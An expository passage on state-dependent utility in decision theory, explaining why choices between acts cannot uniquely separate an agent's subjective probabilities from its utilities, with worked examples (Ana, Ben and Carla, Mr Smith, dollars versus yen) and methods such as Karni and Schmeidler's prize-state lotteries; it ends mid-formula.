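# State-dependent utility: can an agent's choices reveal its values?

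## What does it mean to infer beliefs and values from choices?

Decision theory studies how agents choose, and how they should choose, when they do not know what their actions will bring about. Its standard model describes an agent by *subjective probabilities*, which measure how likely the agent takes various possibilities to be, and *utilities*, which measure how good or bad the agent takes various results to be. Observers can see choices but cannot directly see probabilities or utilities, so for about a century economists, statisticians and philosophers have tried to infer them from choices. The main difficulty they have met is *state-dependent utility*, which means that the value of a result may depend on the circumstances in which it occurs. An observer who overlooks this can misjudge both the agent's beliefs and the agent's values.

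### States, outcomes and acts

The vocabulary comes from the statistician Leonard Savage's *Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954). A *state* is one way the world might be, described as fully as the decision requires. The agent does not know which state is true. An *outcome*, which Savage calls a "consequence", is "anything that may happen to the person". An *act* is a function that assigns an outcome to each state.

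Savage gives the example of a cook making an omelette, with five good eggs already in the bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. Breaking the sixth egg straight into the bowl yields a six-egg omelette in the state where the egg is good and no omelette in the state where it is rotten. Breaking it into a saucer first yields a six-egg omelette in the first state and a five-egg omelette in the second, with a saucer to wash in both. Savage's theory defines an act by its outcome in each state, so two acts with the same outcome in every state count as the same act.

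*Decision Theory* (Bradley 2014) describes someone who can walk to an appointment and arrive a little late, or take a bus, which will get them there early in light traffic and very late in heavy traffic. The person thinks light and heavy traffic are equally likely.

| Act | Heavy traffic (probability ½) | Light traffic (probability ½) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the bus | Arrive late, pay for a ticket: −2 | Arrive early, pay for a ticket: 1 | −0.5 |
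| Walk | Arrive a little late, no ticket: −1 | Arrive a little late, no ticket: −1 | −1 |

The *expected utility* of an act is the average of the utilities of its outcomes in each state, weighted by the probability of that state. For the bus this is (½ × −2) + (½ × 1) = −0.5, which is higher than the −1 for walking, so an agent who maximises expected utility takes the bus. Walking is a *constant act*, one with the same outcome in every state.

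An observer who sees the person board the bus can reason backwards from the choice. If the observer already knows the utilities, the choice is evidence about the person's beliefs. The bus has expected utility 1 − 3p, where p is the probability of heavy traffic, and this exceeds −1 only if p is below two thirds. If the observer knows the probability instead, the choice is evidence about the utilities. An observer who knows neither learns very little, since the person may be optimistic about the traffic or may not mind being late. Separating beliefs from utilities requires further choices, and they must be of a suitable kind.

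### Reading beliefs off bets

On the classic view, bets are the kind of choice suited to inferring an agent's beliefs. The prize is something the agent plainly wants, usually money, and the agent decides only which event to bet on, or at what price. *Do bets reveal beliefs* (Baccelli, 2015) explains that bets are appealing for this purpose because a bettor tries to profit from the way the world goes without trying to change it.

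Savage distrusted asking agents directly about their beliefs instead of inferring them from choices. Many theorists doubted that people have a clear intuition of what "more probable to me than" means, and even if they do, it is unclear how their answers would relate to how they act under uncertainty. Savage was not much interested in beliefs that affect only what people say.

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti (1937), in *La prévision*, held that the terms on which a person would accept a bet on an event show how probable they think the event is. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, quotes this remark as the promise underlying the whole behavioural approach. For example, if an agent regards 30 euros for certain as a fair exchange for a ticket that pays 100 euros if it rains tomorrow and nothing otherwise, the agent's probability of rain is 0.3.

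The reading is correct only if every extra euro is worth as much to the agent as the one before. Suppose the utility of a sum is its square root, and the agent thinks the probability of rain is one half. The ticket then has an expected utility of ½ × √100 = 5, which is also the utility of 25 euros for sure. An observer using de Finetti's rule would conclude that the agent thinks the probability of rain is only one quarter. Baccelli notes in the 2015 paper that the method works for agents who are neutral towards risk.

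The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had already found a way round this, in an essay that appeared in 1931, after his death. Ramsey's idea was to measure utilities first. The observer looks for an event E with a special property: for any two prizes x and y, the agent is indifferent between "x if E happens, y if not" and "y if E happens, x if not". The natural explanation is that the agent gives E a probability of one half. A bet on E then lies exactly midway in utility between its two prizes, so the observer can use such bets to mark off a utility scale, halving the intervals as finely as necessary. With the scale in hand, the observer can turn to any other event A and look for an outcome z that the agent finds exactly as good as "x if A, y if not". The probability of A is then

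p(A) = (u(z) − u(y)) / (u(x) − u(y)).

Ramsey required E to be *ethically neutral*, meaning that the agent does not care about E for its own sake. Baccelli explains in the 2019 paper that this condition is meant to ensure that a prize is worth the same to the agent whether or not E happens.

Savage begins with comparisons of probability and introduces numbers only later. In his example, a man takes a brown egg and a white egg from the icebox and is about to open them. The experimenters offer him a dollar if he picks one of the two and it turns out to be good. If he picks the brown egg, then it is more probable to him that the brown egg is good than that the white one is. Whatever happens, the experimenters will also swap both eggs for two guaranteed good ones, so only the dollar is at stake. Without the swap, the man would have a private interest in the state of the eggs, since a rotten one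 might leave him without breakfast.

### Savage's theorem

Savage's theorem generalizes the egg bet. It starts from an agent with preferences over all acts, meaning every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including many that nobody will ever offer. The notation f ≽ g means that the agent finds f at least as good as g. The first postulate is that these preferences form a consistent ranking, so the agent can compare any two acts, and if f ≽ g and g ≽ h, then f ≽ h. Three further conditions affect what the theorem can establish.

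The *sure-thing principle* is the easiest to accept. Savage describes a businessman who is thinking of buying a property just before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and he would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, so he should buy without knowing. Postulate P2 is the formal version. If two acts have the same outcomes everywhere outside some event B, then replacing those shared outcomes with other shared outcomes must not change the agent's preference between the acts. We can then speak of what the agent prefers *given* B. B is *null* if, given B, the agent is indifferent between all acts. Savage interprets a null event as one the agent considers virtually impossible.

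*P3* requires the agent's ranking of outcomes to stay the same given any event B that is not null. The agent ranks outcomes by ranking the constant acts that yield them. If the agent prefers x to y overall, it must also prefer x to y on learning that B is true.

Savage himself raised an apparent counterexample to P3. A person going on a picnic can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racket and prefers the bathing suit, but would prefer the racket on learning that there will be no water nearby. Savage replies that owning a bathing suit should not count as an outcome. The outcomes are, say, "a refreshing swim with friends" or sitting on a shadeless beach with a new racket while the friends swim. If the analyst describes outcomes fully enough, their ranking should no longer vary with the state. Savage knew that this was a decision about how to apply the model. It creates a problem, because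 the theory includes every assignment of outcomes to states and so now includes the constant act that yields a refreshing swim in every state, even those with no water.

If an agent would rather bet on event A than on event B for one prize, *P4* requires the agent to favour A for any other prize worth winning. Savage thought it would be unreasonable for the man with the eggs to switch his bet from brown to white because the prize had dropped from a dollar to a penny.

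A case that the game theorist Robert Aumann first sketched in a letter to Savage shows how a sensible person could fail this test. In Baccelli's version, Mr Smith is a surgeon whose wife faces an operation that will either cure or kill her, and he gives each result a probability of one half. If she lives, the utility of a sum of money to him will equal the sum. If she dies, he will become cautious, and the utility will be the square root of the sum. He can bet either on her death or on an event of probability one tenth that can happen only if she lives. With a prize of 100, the bet on the unlikely event has an expected utility of 0.1 × 100 = 10 and the bet on her death ½ × √100 = 5, so he bets on the unlikely event. With a prize of 9, the figures are 0.9 and 1.5, so he bets on her death. His beliefs are the same in both cases, but an observer who inferred them from his bets would reach opposite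 conclusions about which event he thinks more likely. Mr Smith is not irrational, and Baccelli warns against mistaking P4, which is a condition for the measurement to work, for a standard of good thinking.

From these conditions, and some technical ones (the agent must care about something, and the states must divide finely enough), Savage proved that there exist a probability p and a utility u such that, for all acts f and g,

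f ≽ g if and only if Σ p(s)·u(f(s)) ≥ Σ p(s)·u(g(s)),

where each sum runs over the states s. Savage's own set of states is infinite, which calls for an integral in place of the sum, but nothing in the present question turns on the difference. A pair of p and u that ranks acts as the agent does is a *representation* of the agent's preferences.

### Acts that pay lotteries

In 1963 Francis Anscombe and Aumann published a version of the theorem that needs only finitely many states, and much of the later work on state-dependent utility uses it. In their version, an act assigns a lottery to each state. The chances in a lottery are known, as with a roulette wheel, but the states have no agreed chances, like the possible winners of a horse race. For example, an act might pay an even chance of 100 euros if it rains and 20 euros for certain if it does not.

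Under the central axiom, *independence*, an agent who prefers f to g still prefers the first when both are mixed with the same third act in the same proportions. A further axiom, *state-independent preference*, is that the agent ranks lotteries the same way in every state that is not null. It covers what Savage divides between P3 and P4, because a ranking of lotteries reflects attitudes to risk as well as the order of the prizes. Mr Smith violates this axiom because he is indifferent between 50 for sure and an even chance of 100 if his wife lives, but prefers the 50 if she dies.

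Measurement is simple in this setting. We set the utility of the best outcome to 1 and that of the worst to 0. If the agent is indifferent between getting some other outcome x for certain and a lottery that gives the best outcome with chance p and otherwise the worst, the utility of x is p. We find the probability of rain by comparing two acts. One gives the best outcome if it rains and the worst if it does not. The other gives, whatever the weather, a lottery with chance q of the best outcome and otherwise the worst. If the agent is indifferent between the acts when q = 0.3, the probability of rain is 0.3. De Finetti's problem with the diminishing value of money does not arise, because both acts involve the same two outcomes. The representation has the same formula as before, except that u(f(s)) is now the expected utility of the lottery that f gives in state s.

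### The uniqueness claim and state-dependent utility

Both theorems usually come with a claim that only one probability function fits the agent's preferences, and only one utility function does, apart from the choice of a zero point and a unit. If u fits, so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit record the same temperatures on different scales. If we multiply the utilities in the bus example by 10 and add 30, the bus yields 10 or 40 and walking yields 20, and the bus still has the higher expected utility, 25 to 20.

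The economist David Kreps called Savage's theorem "the crowning glory of choice theory". Baccelli describes how statisticians and game theorists, who often assume that an agent has certain probabilities, have relied on the theorem for assurance that those probabilities correspond to something in behaviour.

In the formula, however, u(x) depends only on the outcome x. Savage's set-up requires an outcome to be equally desirable in every state where it occurs, which Bradley counts among its stringent conditions. Many ordinary things don't meet this condition. An umbrella, for example, is valuable in rain but a slight burden to carry in sunshine. A *state-dependent utility* is a function u(x, s) that lets the value of an outcome vary with the state s. It might give the umbrella a value of 5 in rain and −1 in sunshine. The expected utility of an act f is then Σ p(s)·u(f(s), s). Such functions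 are routine outside the measurement of belief. Baccelli points out that insurance economists commonly assume that the utility of money depends on a person's health.

Suppose someone would pay for an umbrella on learning that it will rain, and pay to get rid of it on learning that it won't. Their choices visibly violate P3, and Savage would respond by redescribing the outcome as "staying dry". But utility can also depend on the state without changing any ranking. Someone might get half as much utility from every prize on a wet day as on a dry one, yet rank all prizes, and all lotteries over them, the same way on both.

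This threatens the uniqueness claim because the appeal of a bet on rain depends on the probability of rain multiplied by the prize's value when it rains. A person who will stake only a little on rain may think rain is unlikely, or may just value winning less on a wet day. P3 and P4 do not rule out the second explanation, as long as rain reduces the differences in value between all prizes by the same proportion.

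## Why do the same choices fit many pairs of probability and utility?

The ambiguity in bets on rain extends to every act in Savage's theory, and a few lines of algebra show why.

### Rescaling a representation

Suppose that a probability p and a state-independent utility u represent an agent's preferences. Take any other probability q that gives zero to the same states as p. In the remaining states its values can be whatever we like, as long as they are positive and add up to 1. For each of those states, define a new utility

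v(x, s) = [p(s)/q(s)]·u(x) + b(s),

where b(s) is any number and can differ from one state to the next. The factor p(s)/q(s) changes the *value scale* of the state, which is how much differences between outcomes matter there. The term b(s) changes its *value level*, which is how good the state is in itself, whatever the agent receives in it.

The expected utility of an act f is now

Σ q(s)·v(f(s), s) = Σ q(s)·[p(s)/q(s)]·u(f(s)) + Σ q(s)·b(s) = Σ p(s)·u(f(s)) + Σ q(s)·b(s).

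In the middle expression, q(s) cancels, which leaves the old expected utility. The final sum does not involve f, so it is the same for every act. The new pair therefore gives each act its old expected utility plus a constant, so f ranks above g under (q, v) exactly when it does under (p, u). States with probability zero contribute nothing under either pair, so v can take any values there.

An act's appeal is the sum of its outcomes' values, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. If we halve the probability of a state and double the value of every outcome in that state, these products stay the same.

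Since q is almost entirely free, all agents who satisfy Savage's axioms could share one probability function, however differently they bet, as Baccelli (2021) points out in *Expected Utility in 3D*. Suppose an optimist bets as if the probability of rain were 0.1 and a pessimist bets as if it were 0.9. We can describe both as giving rain a probability of 0.5 if the optimist has a value scale of 0.2 in rain and 1.8 in dry weather, and the pessimist has the reverse. They then agree about the weather and differ only in how much they value winning in each state.

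### Three people and the weather

An example with two states and three prizes illustrates the rescaling. The states are rain and dry weather, and the prizes are nothing, a meal and a concert ticket. Ana thinks the two states are equally likely and values the prizes the same in both. Ben thinks dry weather is twice as likely as rain, but cares twice as much about prizes when it rains. Carla shares Ben's beliefs and value scales, but also likes dry days for their own sake.

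| | Probability of rain | Nothing, meal, ticket in rain | Nothing, meal, ticket in dry weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1/2 | 0, 4, 12 | 0, 4, 12 |
| Ben | 1/3 | 0, 6, 18 | 0, 3, 9 |
| Carla | 1/3 | −3, 3, 15 | 6, 9, 15 |

Ben's values are Ana's multiplied by (1/2)/(1/3) = 3/2 in rain and by (1/2)/(2/3) = 3/4 in dry weather. Carla's are Ben's minus 3 in rain and plus 6 in dry weather. Each of them now chooses among three acts.

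| Act | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket if it rains, nothing if dry | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Meal in either case | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Meal if it rains, ticket if dry | 8 | 8 | 11 |

For the last act, Ana's expected utility is (1/2 × 4) + (1/2 × 12) = 8, Ben's is (1/3 × 6) + (2/3 × 9) = 8, and Carla's is (1/3 × 3) + (2/3 × 15) = 11. Carla's expected utility is always 3 higher than the others', which doesn't affect any choice. All three would choose alike from any set of acts, including acts that pay lotteries, so an observer who knew every such choice could not tell them apart.

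Ramsey's method fails here too. Rain passes his test for an event of probability one half, because Ana, Ben and Carla are all indifferent to which of two prizes they get if it rains and which they get if it doesn't. Yet Ben and Carla give rain a probability of one third. Baccelli uses the same figures to make this point in the 2019 paper. Ramsey also requires the event to be ethically neutral, which would exclude people like Ben and Carla. But they make the same choices between acts as Ana, so an observer who relies on those choices can't check whether the condition holds.

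### What choices fix and what they leave open

Data *identify* a quantity if only one value of it fits them, apart from an arbitrary choice of scale. In *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, the economists Edi Karni and David Schmeidler (1980) state exactly what choices between acts identify. Their acts yield lotteries, as Anscombe and Aumann's do. They assume that the agent's ranking of acts is consistent, satisfies independence and has no sudden jumps. They assume nothing about how preferences in different states relate to each other, and the available prizes can differ between states.

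It follows that there is a function w(x, s), called an evaluation function, such that the agent ranks acts f by the sum of w(f(s), s) over the states. Any other function that gives the same ranking has the form c·w(x, s) + d(s), where c is positive and the same for all states, while d(s) can differ between states. The evaluation function reflects the agent's beliefs as well as its values. If the agent has a probability p and a state-dependent utility u, then w(x, s) is p(s)·u(x, s), and the agent's choices do not determine how to split this product into p and u.

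For Ana, w assigns 0, 2 and 6 to nothing, the meal and the ticket, in both rain and dry weather. It assigns the same values for Ben; for the ticket, 1/3 × 18 and 2/3 × 9 are both 6. Carla's values are 1 lower in rain and 4 higher in dry weather, a difference that d(s) allows.

| Quantity | Do choices between acts fix it? |
|---|---|
| How the agent ranks outcomes, and lotteries over them, in a non-null state | Yes |
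| The relative size of value differences in a non-null state (meal to ticket is twice nothing to meal) | Yes |
| Probability multiplied by value scale, for one non-null state compared with another | Yes |
| The probability of a non-null state | No, except that it is above zero |
| The value scale of a non-null state | No |
| The value level of a state | No |
| Whether the agent thinks a null state impossible or does not care what it receives there | No |

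Choices alone do not fix an agent's probabilities or value scales, but an observer who knew one could work out the other from the choices. For example, if the observer learned from another source that Ben cares twice as much about prizes in the rain, Ben's choices would then reveal Ben's probability of rain. The value level is harder to learn because it does not affect choices at all. An act determines what the agent will have in each state but not which state the agent will be in, so Carla's fondness for dry days cannot affect Carla's choices.

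Baccelli points out that choices leave beliefs almost wholly open but settle a good deal about values. The rescaling preserves how the agent ranks outcomes in each non-null state, how it ranks the differences between them, and how averse it is to risk. Baccelli observes that for most decision theorists, measuring utility never meant more than this, unless they also wanted to measure beliefs or compare one person's utility with another's. That is a fair description of the practice, but it covers values only within one state at a time. Whether Ben cares more about a concert on a wet day than on a dry one is also a question about his values, and his choices don't settle it any more than they settle how likely he thinks rain is.

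Null states reveal less about an agent's beliefs than Savage supposed. A state is null if the agent is indifferent to what it receives there, and Savage took this indifference as a sign that the agent thinks the state impossible. In the 2015 paper, Baccelli imagines asking a local expert who will win an election in a remote country. The expert is sure that a certain candidate will win, and regards this as such a disaster that no amount of money would matter afterwards. The expert would therefore give up nothing for a bet on that candidate. On Savage's interpretation, this would mean the expert thinks the candidate has no chance, when in fact the expert is sure the candidate will win.

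The derivation's requirement that q give zero to the same states as p is stricter than necessary. We can give a null state a positive probability as long as we also give all outcomes in it the same value, since that adds the same amount to every act. So q only has to be positive in every non-null state and below 1 in every null state. All we can then safely conclude about the agent's beliefs is that if it cares what it receives in a state, it does not think that state has probability zero. Baccelli stresses that we can never conclude that the agent thinks one event more likely than another.

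Watching the agent learn that the true state lies in some event F doesn't reveal which probabilities and utility it has either. By Bayes' rule, the standard way of revising probabilities, the agent divides the probability of each remaining state by the probability of F. Two agents who choose alike but start with different probabilities can still have different ones after the revision, if more than one state remains possible. But *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities* (Karni and Schmeidler, 1991) notes that two such revised probabilities, each with its own utility, still yield the same preferences given F.

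How much this matters depends on what the observer wants. An insurer who only wants to predict which policies people will buy can often work with w without splitting it into probability and utility. Baccelli describes theorists who recommend this, and objects that they have given up on finding out what anyone believes. Mrs Smith, who is deciding whether to have the operation, wants her husband's professional opinion of her chances, so a forecast of his betting would be no use to her.

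### Why Savage's postulates do not settle the matter

Savage's postulates P3 and P4 exclude some state-dependent values, but not all. The previous example of Mr Smith, who becomes more cautious with money if his wife dies, violated P4. In Baccelli's version, Mr Smith instead becomes an ascetic if she dies. He thinks she will live with probability two thirds, in which case he will value money as usual. If she dies, money will have negative utility for him, with 100 euros worth −100. Overall he still prefers more money to less, since 2/3 × 100 is greater than 1/3 × 100. But he would rather bet on an impossible event, which has an expected utility of zero, than on his wife's death, which has a negative one. An observer who inferred his beliefs from his bets would have to conclude that he thinks her death is less likely than an impossible event. P3 excludes this case because his ranking of sums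 of money reverses if she dies.

Suppose instead that if his wife died, Mr Smith would be downhearted but carry on with his life, enjoying everything half as much, so that 100 euros would have a utility of 50 instead of 100. He thinks she is as likely to live as to die. A bet of 100 euros on her survival is then worth 1/2 × 100 = 50 to him, and the same bet on her death is worth 1/2 × 50 = 25. He prefers to bet on her survival whatever the prize, and he prefers more money to less whatever happens, so he satisfies P3, P4 and the rest of Savage's postulates. From his bets, Savage would infer that he gives her a two-thirds chance of surviving.

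P3 and P4 do not catch the downhearted Mr Smith because they are conditions on preferences. The rescaled pair (q, v) represents the same preferences as (p, u), so any condition on preferences that holds under one description holds under the other. We can also check this directly. In each non-null state v is u multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant, so outcomes keep their order, as P3 requires. As for P4, the advantage of winning x rather than y if A happens is

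Σ q(s)·[v(x, s) − v(y, s)] = p(A)·[u(x) − u(y)],

where the sum runs over the states in A. An event with a higher p is therefore the better one to bet on for every prize, even if the agent's actual beliefs are q.

Making P3 or P4 stricter would not work either, for the same reason. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane, who made the problem widely known among statisticians, concluded in 1995 that state-independent utility is "ineffable in Savage's language of preference over acts".

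Two assumptions are easily confused here. *State-independent preference* means that the agent ranks lotteries the same way in every non-null state, which observers can test by offering choices. If this and the other axioms hold, there is at least one representation whose utility is the same in every state. *State-independent utility* is the further assumption that this representation is the right one. Karni, in a 2008 article that Baccelli quotes, calls this second assumption a "convention" and says that it has no consequences for behaviour. Ana, Ben and Carla all have state-independent preferences, but only Ana has state-independent utility.

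Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, suggests a historical reason why people confuse the probability in the state-independent representation with a person's actual belief. Early theorists wanted to predict choices and define subjective probability clearly. The state-independent representation was good enough for both purposes, so it became the default. Later researchers who wanted to know what people actually believe adopted this default and treated its probability as the person's belief. Tsakas reports that nearly all methods of eliciting beliefs measure this probability.

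The error can be large. In Tsakas's example, a neurological disease has left a man paralysed, and he may or may not recover within a year. His wife is indifferent between buying and not buying insurance that costs 10,000 dollars and pays 100,000 if he stays paralysed. If she buys it, she loses 10,000 if he recovers and gains 90,000 if he does not. If a dollar is worth the same to her either way, she must think the chance of continued paralysis is 10 per cent. But extra money may well be worth more to her if her husband is well enough to enjoy it with her. If it is worth twice as much, the same indifference implies a chance of 2/11, or about 18 per cent, and if it is worth nine times as much, the chance is 50 per cent. Insurance companies, doctors and courts deal with many decisions like this one, in which the uncertain event also changes the value of money to a person.

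### Aumann's letter and other early warnings

Aumann raised this difficulty with Savage in a January 1971 letter, which the Belgian economist Jacques Drèze later published as an appendix to one of his own chapters (*Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*, 1987). Aumann's objection was essentially the case of the downhearted husband, whose preference for betting on his wife's survival is entirely reasonable but misleads anyone who takes it as a sign of what he expects.

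Savage answered that the problem was serious but that he was, as Tsakas quotes him, "willing to live with it until something better comes along". He also repeated his reply about the bathing suit, that the analyst should describe outcomes more fully. Mr Smith receives either "100 dollars and my wife is alive" or "100 dollars and my wife is dead", and it is not odd to value these differently. Savage admitted that such talk could seem grotesque, because a person would have to be able to say that he would not mind being hanged, so long as it did no harm to his health or reputation.

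Baccelli raises two objections to this reply. First, as with the refreshing swim, the theory must now rank an act that yields "100 dollars and my wife is alive" even in the state where she dies. Second, if we always build the state into the outcome, no one's utility can ever count as state-dependent. P3 and P4 were meant to be conditions that a person's preferences might fail, but redescribing the outcomes would remove every apparent failure, including those that insurance economists study without difficulty.

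The reply also doesn't stop us from rescaling a utility over the new outcomes just as we rescaled the old one, so Savage still has to assume that "100 dollars and my wife is alive" is equally good in every state. This is easier to believe than the original assumption about money, since the description already includes what Mr Smith cares about. But applying it requires choices between acts that nobody could carry out.

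Baccelli traces the problem to an article that Drèze published in French in 1961, before Aumann raised it. Kenneth Arrow met it in 1974 while studying insurance for losses that money cannot repair. Karni and Schmeidler report that he deliberately assumed objective probabilities, claiming that without that assumption, observation could not uniquely separate a person's tastes from their beliefs. They comment that this depends on how far we can reasonably restrict behaviour. The statistician Herman Rubin put the claim in the title of a 1987 paper, which includes the phrase "the nonseparability of utility from prior". A *prior* is the probability a person starts from before seeing the data. Karni returned to the problem in 1996, when the downhearted kind of case was still the least familiar.

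Drèze and Rustichini confirm in their survey, *State-dependent utility and decision theory*, that choices do not identify subjective probabilities in "games against nature", where the agent can bet on the state but not affect it.

### Dollars and yen

In *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990), Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane show that the choice of a currency can be enough to create this ambiguity between probability and utility, even without the strong feelings involved in a spouse's illness or a disastrous election.

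An agent is uncertain about a future exchange rate. A dollar will be worth 100 yen in state 1, 125 yen in state 2 and 150 yen in state 3, and the agent will be able to change money at that rate without a fee. An observer offers bets in dollars and finds that, for each state, the agent values a ticket paying one dollar in that state at a third of a dollar for certain. Every additional dollar is worth as much to the agent as the last. The usual method gives each state a probability of 1/3.

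Another observer offers the same agent bets in yen. A yen is worth 1 cent in state 1, 0.8 cents in state 2 and 0.667 cents in state 3. Before the agent knows the state, one yen for certain is worth the average of these values, 0.822 cents. A ticket that pays one yen only in state 1 is worth a third of 1 cent, or 0.333 cents, which is .4054 of 0.822 cents. The agent therefore exchanges this ticket for .4054 of a yen. The same calculation for states 2 and 3 gives .3243 and .2703.

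| State | Yen per dollar | Value of one yen | Probability from dollar bets | Probability from yen bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 cent | .3333 | .4054 |
| 2 | 125 | 0.8 cents | .3333 | .3243 |
| 3 | 150 | 0.667 cents | .3333 | .2703 |

Suppose an interviewer in Tokyo wants to know how likely the agent thinks state 3 is. The interviewer offers a ticket that pays 150 yen in state 3 and nothing otherwise, and asks what sum in yen would be just as good. In state 3, 150 yen will be worth a dollar, so the agent values the ticket at 33.33 cents. At 0.822 cents per yen, that is 40.54 yen. The interviewer divides 40.54 by 150 and concludes that the agent's probability for state 3 is .2703.

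An interviewer in New York offers the agent a ticket that pays one dollar in state 3. The agent prices it at 33.33 cents, so the interviewer records a probability of one third. The two interviewers have offered the same ticket, since 150 yen and one dollar are worth the same in state 3. They get different probabilities because each compares the ticket with a sum that is certain in only one currency. The 40.54 yen will be worth 40.54 cents in state 1, 32.43 cents in state 2 and 27.03 cents in state 3, so in dollars they are a gamble with an average value of 33.33 cents.

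The agent is coherent. All the prices come from one consistent ranking of acts, and the dollar and yen probabilities each add up to 1. Nobody could be sure of a profit by trading with the agent in both currencies. The two sets of probabilities are related by the rescaling described at the start of this section. In the New York description, the probabilities are equal, a dollar has the same value in every state, and the value of a yen varies. In the Tokyo description, the probabilities are unequal, a yen has the same value in every state, and a dollar is worth 100, 125 or 150 times as much as a yen, depending on the state.

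If offered both currencies at once, the agent would choose 120 yen over a dollar on learning that state 1 holds, but the dollar over 120 yen on learning that either of the other two states holds. This reversal violates P3. Dollars and yen therefore cannot both have a constant value across states, but both may vary in value, for example if the agent really wants a holiday in Portugal.

The standard claim that only one probability fits an agent's preferences is true only if we count particular outcomes as equally valuable in every state. Constant acts do not provide a fixed standard, because "40 yen in every state" and "33 cents in every state" are both constant acts, yet the value of each varies between states when measured in the other currency. Savage's small worlds, his coarse descriptions of a decision, raise the same question about which outcomes to treat as constant. The agent's choices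 do not determine whether one of the resulting pairs of probability and utility is the agent's own.

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane later extended the point to statistics in *The Effect of Exchange Rates on Statistical Decisions* (2011). Statisticians rank possible decisions by expected loss and generally treat loss as a number without units. The paper examines how the units in which the loss is paid affect that ranking.

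### Choosing the constant for convenience

Economists sometimes need a probability to state a theorem and are content to choose one. Arrow proved that a risk-averse person will put some money into a risky asset if and only if its expected return is higher than a safe asset's. But if the person's preferences depend on the state, this condition has no clear meaning, because the risky asset's expected return can be higher than the safe one's under one probability that fits the person's choices and lower under another.

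In their 1991 paper, Karni and Schmeidler restore Arrow's theorem by setting the value scales so that, at the person's present wealth, the first extra dollar is worth the same in every state. This leaves only one probability, and the theorem holds with it. They note that this probability need not represent what the person believes.

Their life-insurance example shows why. A person thinks they are equally likely to be alive or dead at the end of a period, and cares about money in either case. The utility of a sum equals the sum if the person lives and its square root if the person dies. With a wealth of 100 dollars, an extra dollar adds 1 to utility if the person lives and about 0.05 if the person dies, so the probability of death inferred from the person's choices is 0.05/1.05, or 4.8 per cent. With a wealth of 25 dollars, the extra dollar adds about 0.1 if the person dies, and the inferred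 probability nearly doubles to 9.1 per cent, although the person still believes that the probability of death is one half.

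## Do hypothetical choices separate probability from utility?

To find Ben's probability of rain, an observer needs some other source of information about his value scales. One option is to name a probability of rain and ask Ben what he would choose if rain had that probability. Ben does not need his own beliefs about the weather to answer, so his answers should depend only on his values.

### Preferences under a stipulated probability

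In *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983) built a theory on such questions. It uses both the agent's actual ranking of acts and the ranking the agent would give the same acts if the states had certain stipulated probabilities, all above zero. A *consistency axiom* connects the two rankings. In Wakker's (1987) version, from *Subjective Probabilities for State Dependent Continuous Utility*, the agent must rank lotteries within each non-null state the same way in both cases. For example, a new forecast may change whether Ben bets on rain, but not whether he prefers a ticket to a meal if it rains.

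Let p be the agent's actual probability and p̂ the stipulated one. Actual choices reveal the products p(s)·u(x, s), up to a common scale and a constant for each state. Hypothetical choices reveal p̂(s)·u(x, s) in the same way. Within a state, the value differences inferred from actual choices are therefore p(s)/p̂(s) times those inferred from hypothetical ones, up to a common scale. The observer knows p̂(s), so multiplying this ratio by p̂(s) gives p(s) up to the same scale. The scale is fixed because the probabilities must add up to 1.

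Given his actual probabilities, Ben is indifferent between getting a ticket only if it rains and getting one only if it is dry, since each has an expected utility of 6. If he supposes that rain has a probability of one half, the rain ticket is worth ½ × 18 = 9 and the dry-weather ticket ½ × 9 = 4.5. The ratios of actual to hypothetical value are 6/9 = 2/3 for rain and 6/4.5 = 4/3 for dry weather. Multiplying each by the supposed probability of one half gives Ben's actual probabilities, 1/3 and 2/3. Ana would stay indifferent between the two tickets, so the observer can now tell her from Ben. Carla would still answer as Ben does, because once the probability of rain is given, her fondness for dry days adds the same amount to the expected utility of every act.

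Karni and the economist Philippe Mongin identify a weakness in this method in *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* (2000). The method depends on an arbitrary auxiliary probability, the stipulated one, so the probability it yields may not be unique. This is easy to see in Wakker's version, where the consistency axiom does not mention the stipulated numbers and the observer introduces them only in the calculation.

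Suppose the observer asks Ana to imagine that rain has a probability of one half, but she imagines two thirds. The ticket in the rain is then worth 2/3 × 12 = 8 to her and the ticket in dry weather 1/3 × 12 = 4. The ratio is two to one, the same as Ben's, so all her answers will match his. An observer who calculates with one half will conclude that Ana thinks rain has a probability of one third, when she really thinks it is one half. Calculating with two thirds would give the right result, but the observer can't learn from Ana's answers that she imagined two thirds.

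### Lotteries that pick the state

An earlier system, from Karni and Schmeidler's 1980 paper, avoids this problem. It uses *prize-state lotteries*, which assign known chances to pairs of a prize and a state, such as "a meal on a wet day". We can imagine a randomising device that determines both the agent's prize and the weather.

Karni and Schmeidler introduce the idea with a football fan who can watch a game in an open stadium or on television at home. If the forecast gives a 15 per cent chance of rain, going to the stadium becomes a prize-state lottery, with a 15 per cent chance of watching there in the rain and an 85 per cent chance of good weather. The fan can say in advance what they would do given such a forecast. For example, they might stay at home unless the chance of rain is below 10 per cent. The 1983 method uses choices like this, with one stipulated probability at a time. But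 Karni and Schmeidler also ask the fan to compare lotteries with different chances of rain. In the extreme case, the fan must say whether they would rather be in the stadium in the rain or at home in sunshine.

The agent now ranks both acts and prize-state lotteries. Both rankings must be consistent, satisfy independence and have no sudden jumps. To connect them, Karni and Schmeidler turn each lottery that gives every state some chance into an act by dividing the chance of each prize-state pair by the total chance of that state. For example, a lottery with a 10 per cent chance each of a meal in the rain and a ticket in the rain becomes an act that gives an even chance of a meal or a ticket if it rains.

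The consistency axiom applies to two such lotteries that differ only in what they give in one state. If the agent prefers the act corresponding to one of them, it must also prefer that lottery. If the state is not null, the reverse must hold too.

Suppose these conditions hold and the agent is not indifferent between all acts. Karni and Schmeidler prove that there are then a probability p and a state-dependent utility u such that the agent ranks acts f by

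Σ p(s)·u(f(s), s), summed over states,

and ranks prize-state lotteries k by

Σ k(x, s)·u(x, s), summed over prize-state pairs,

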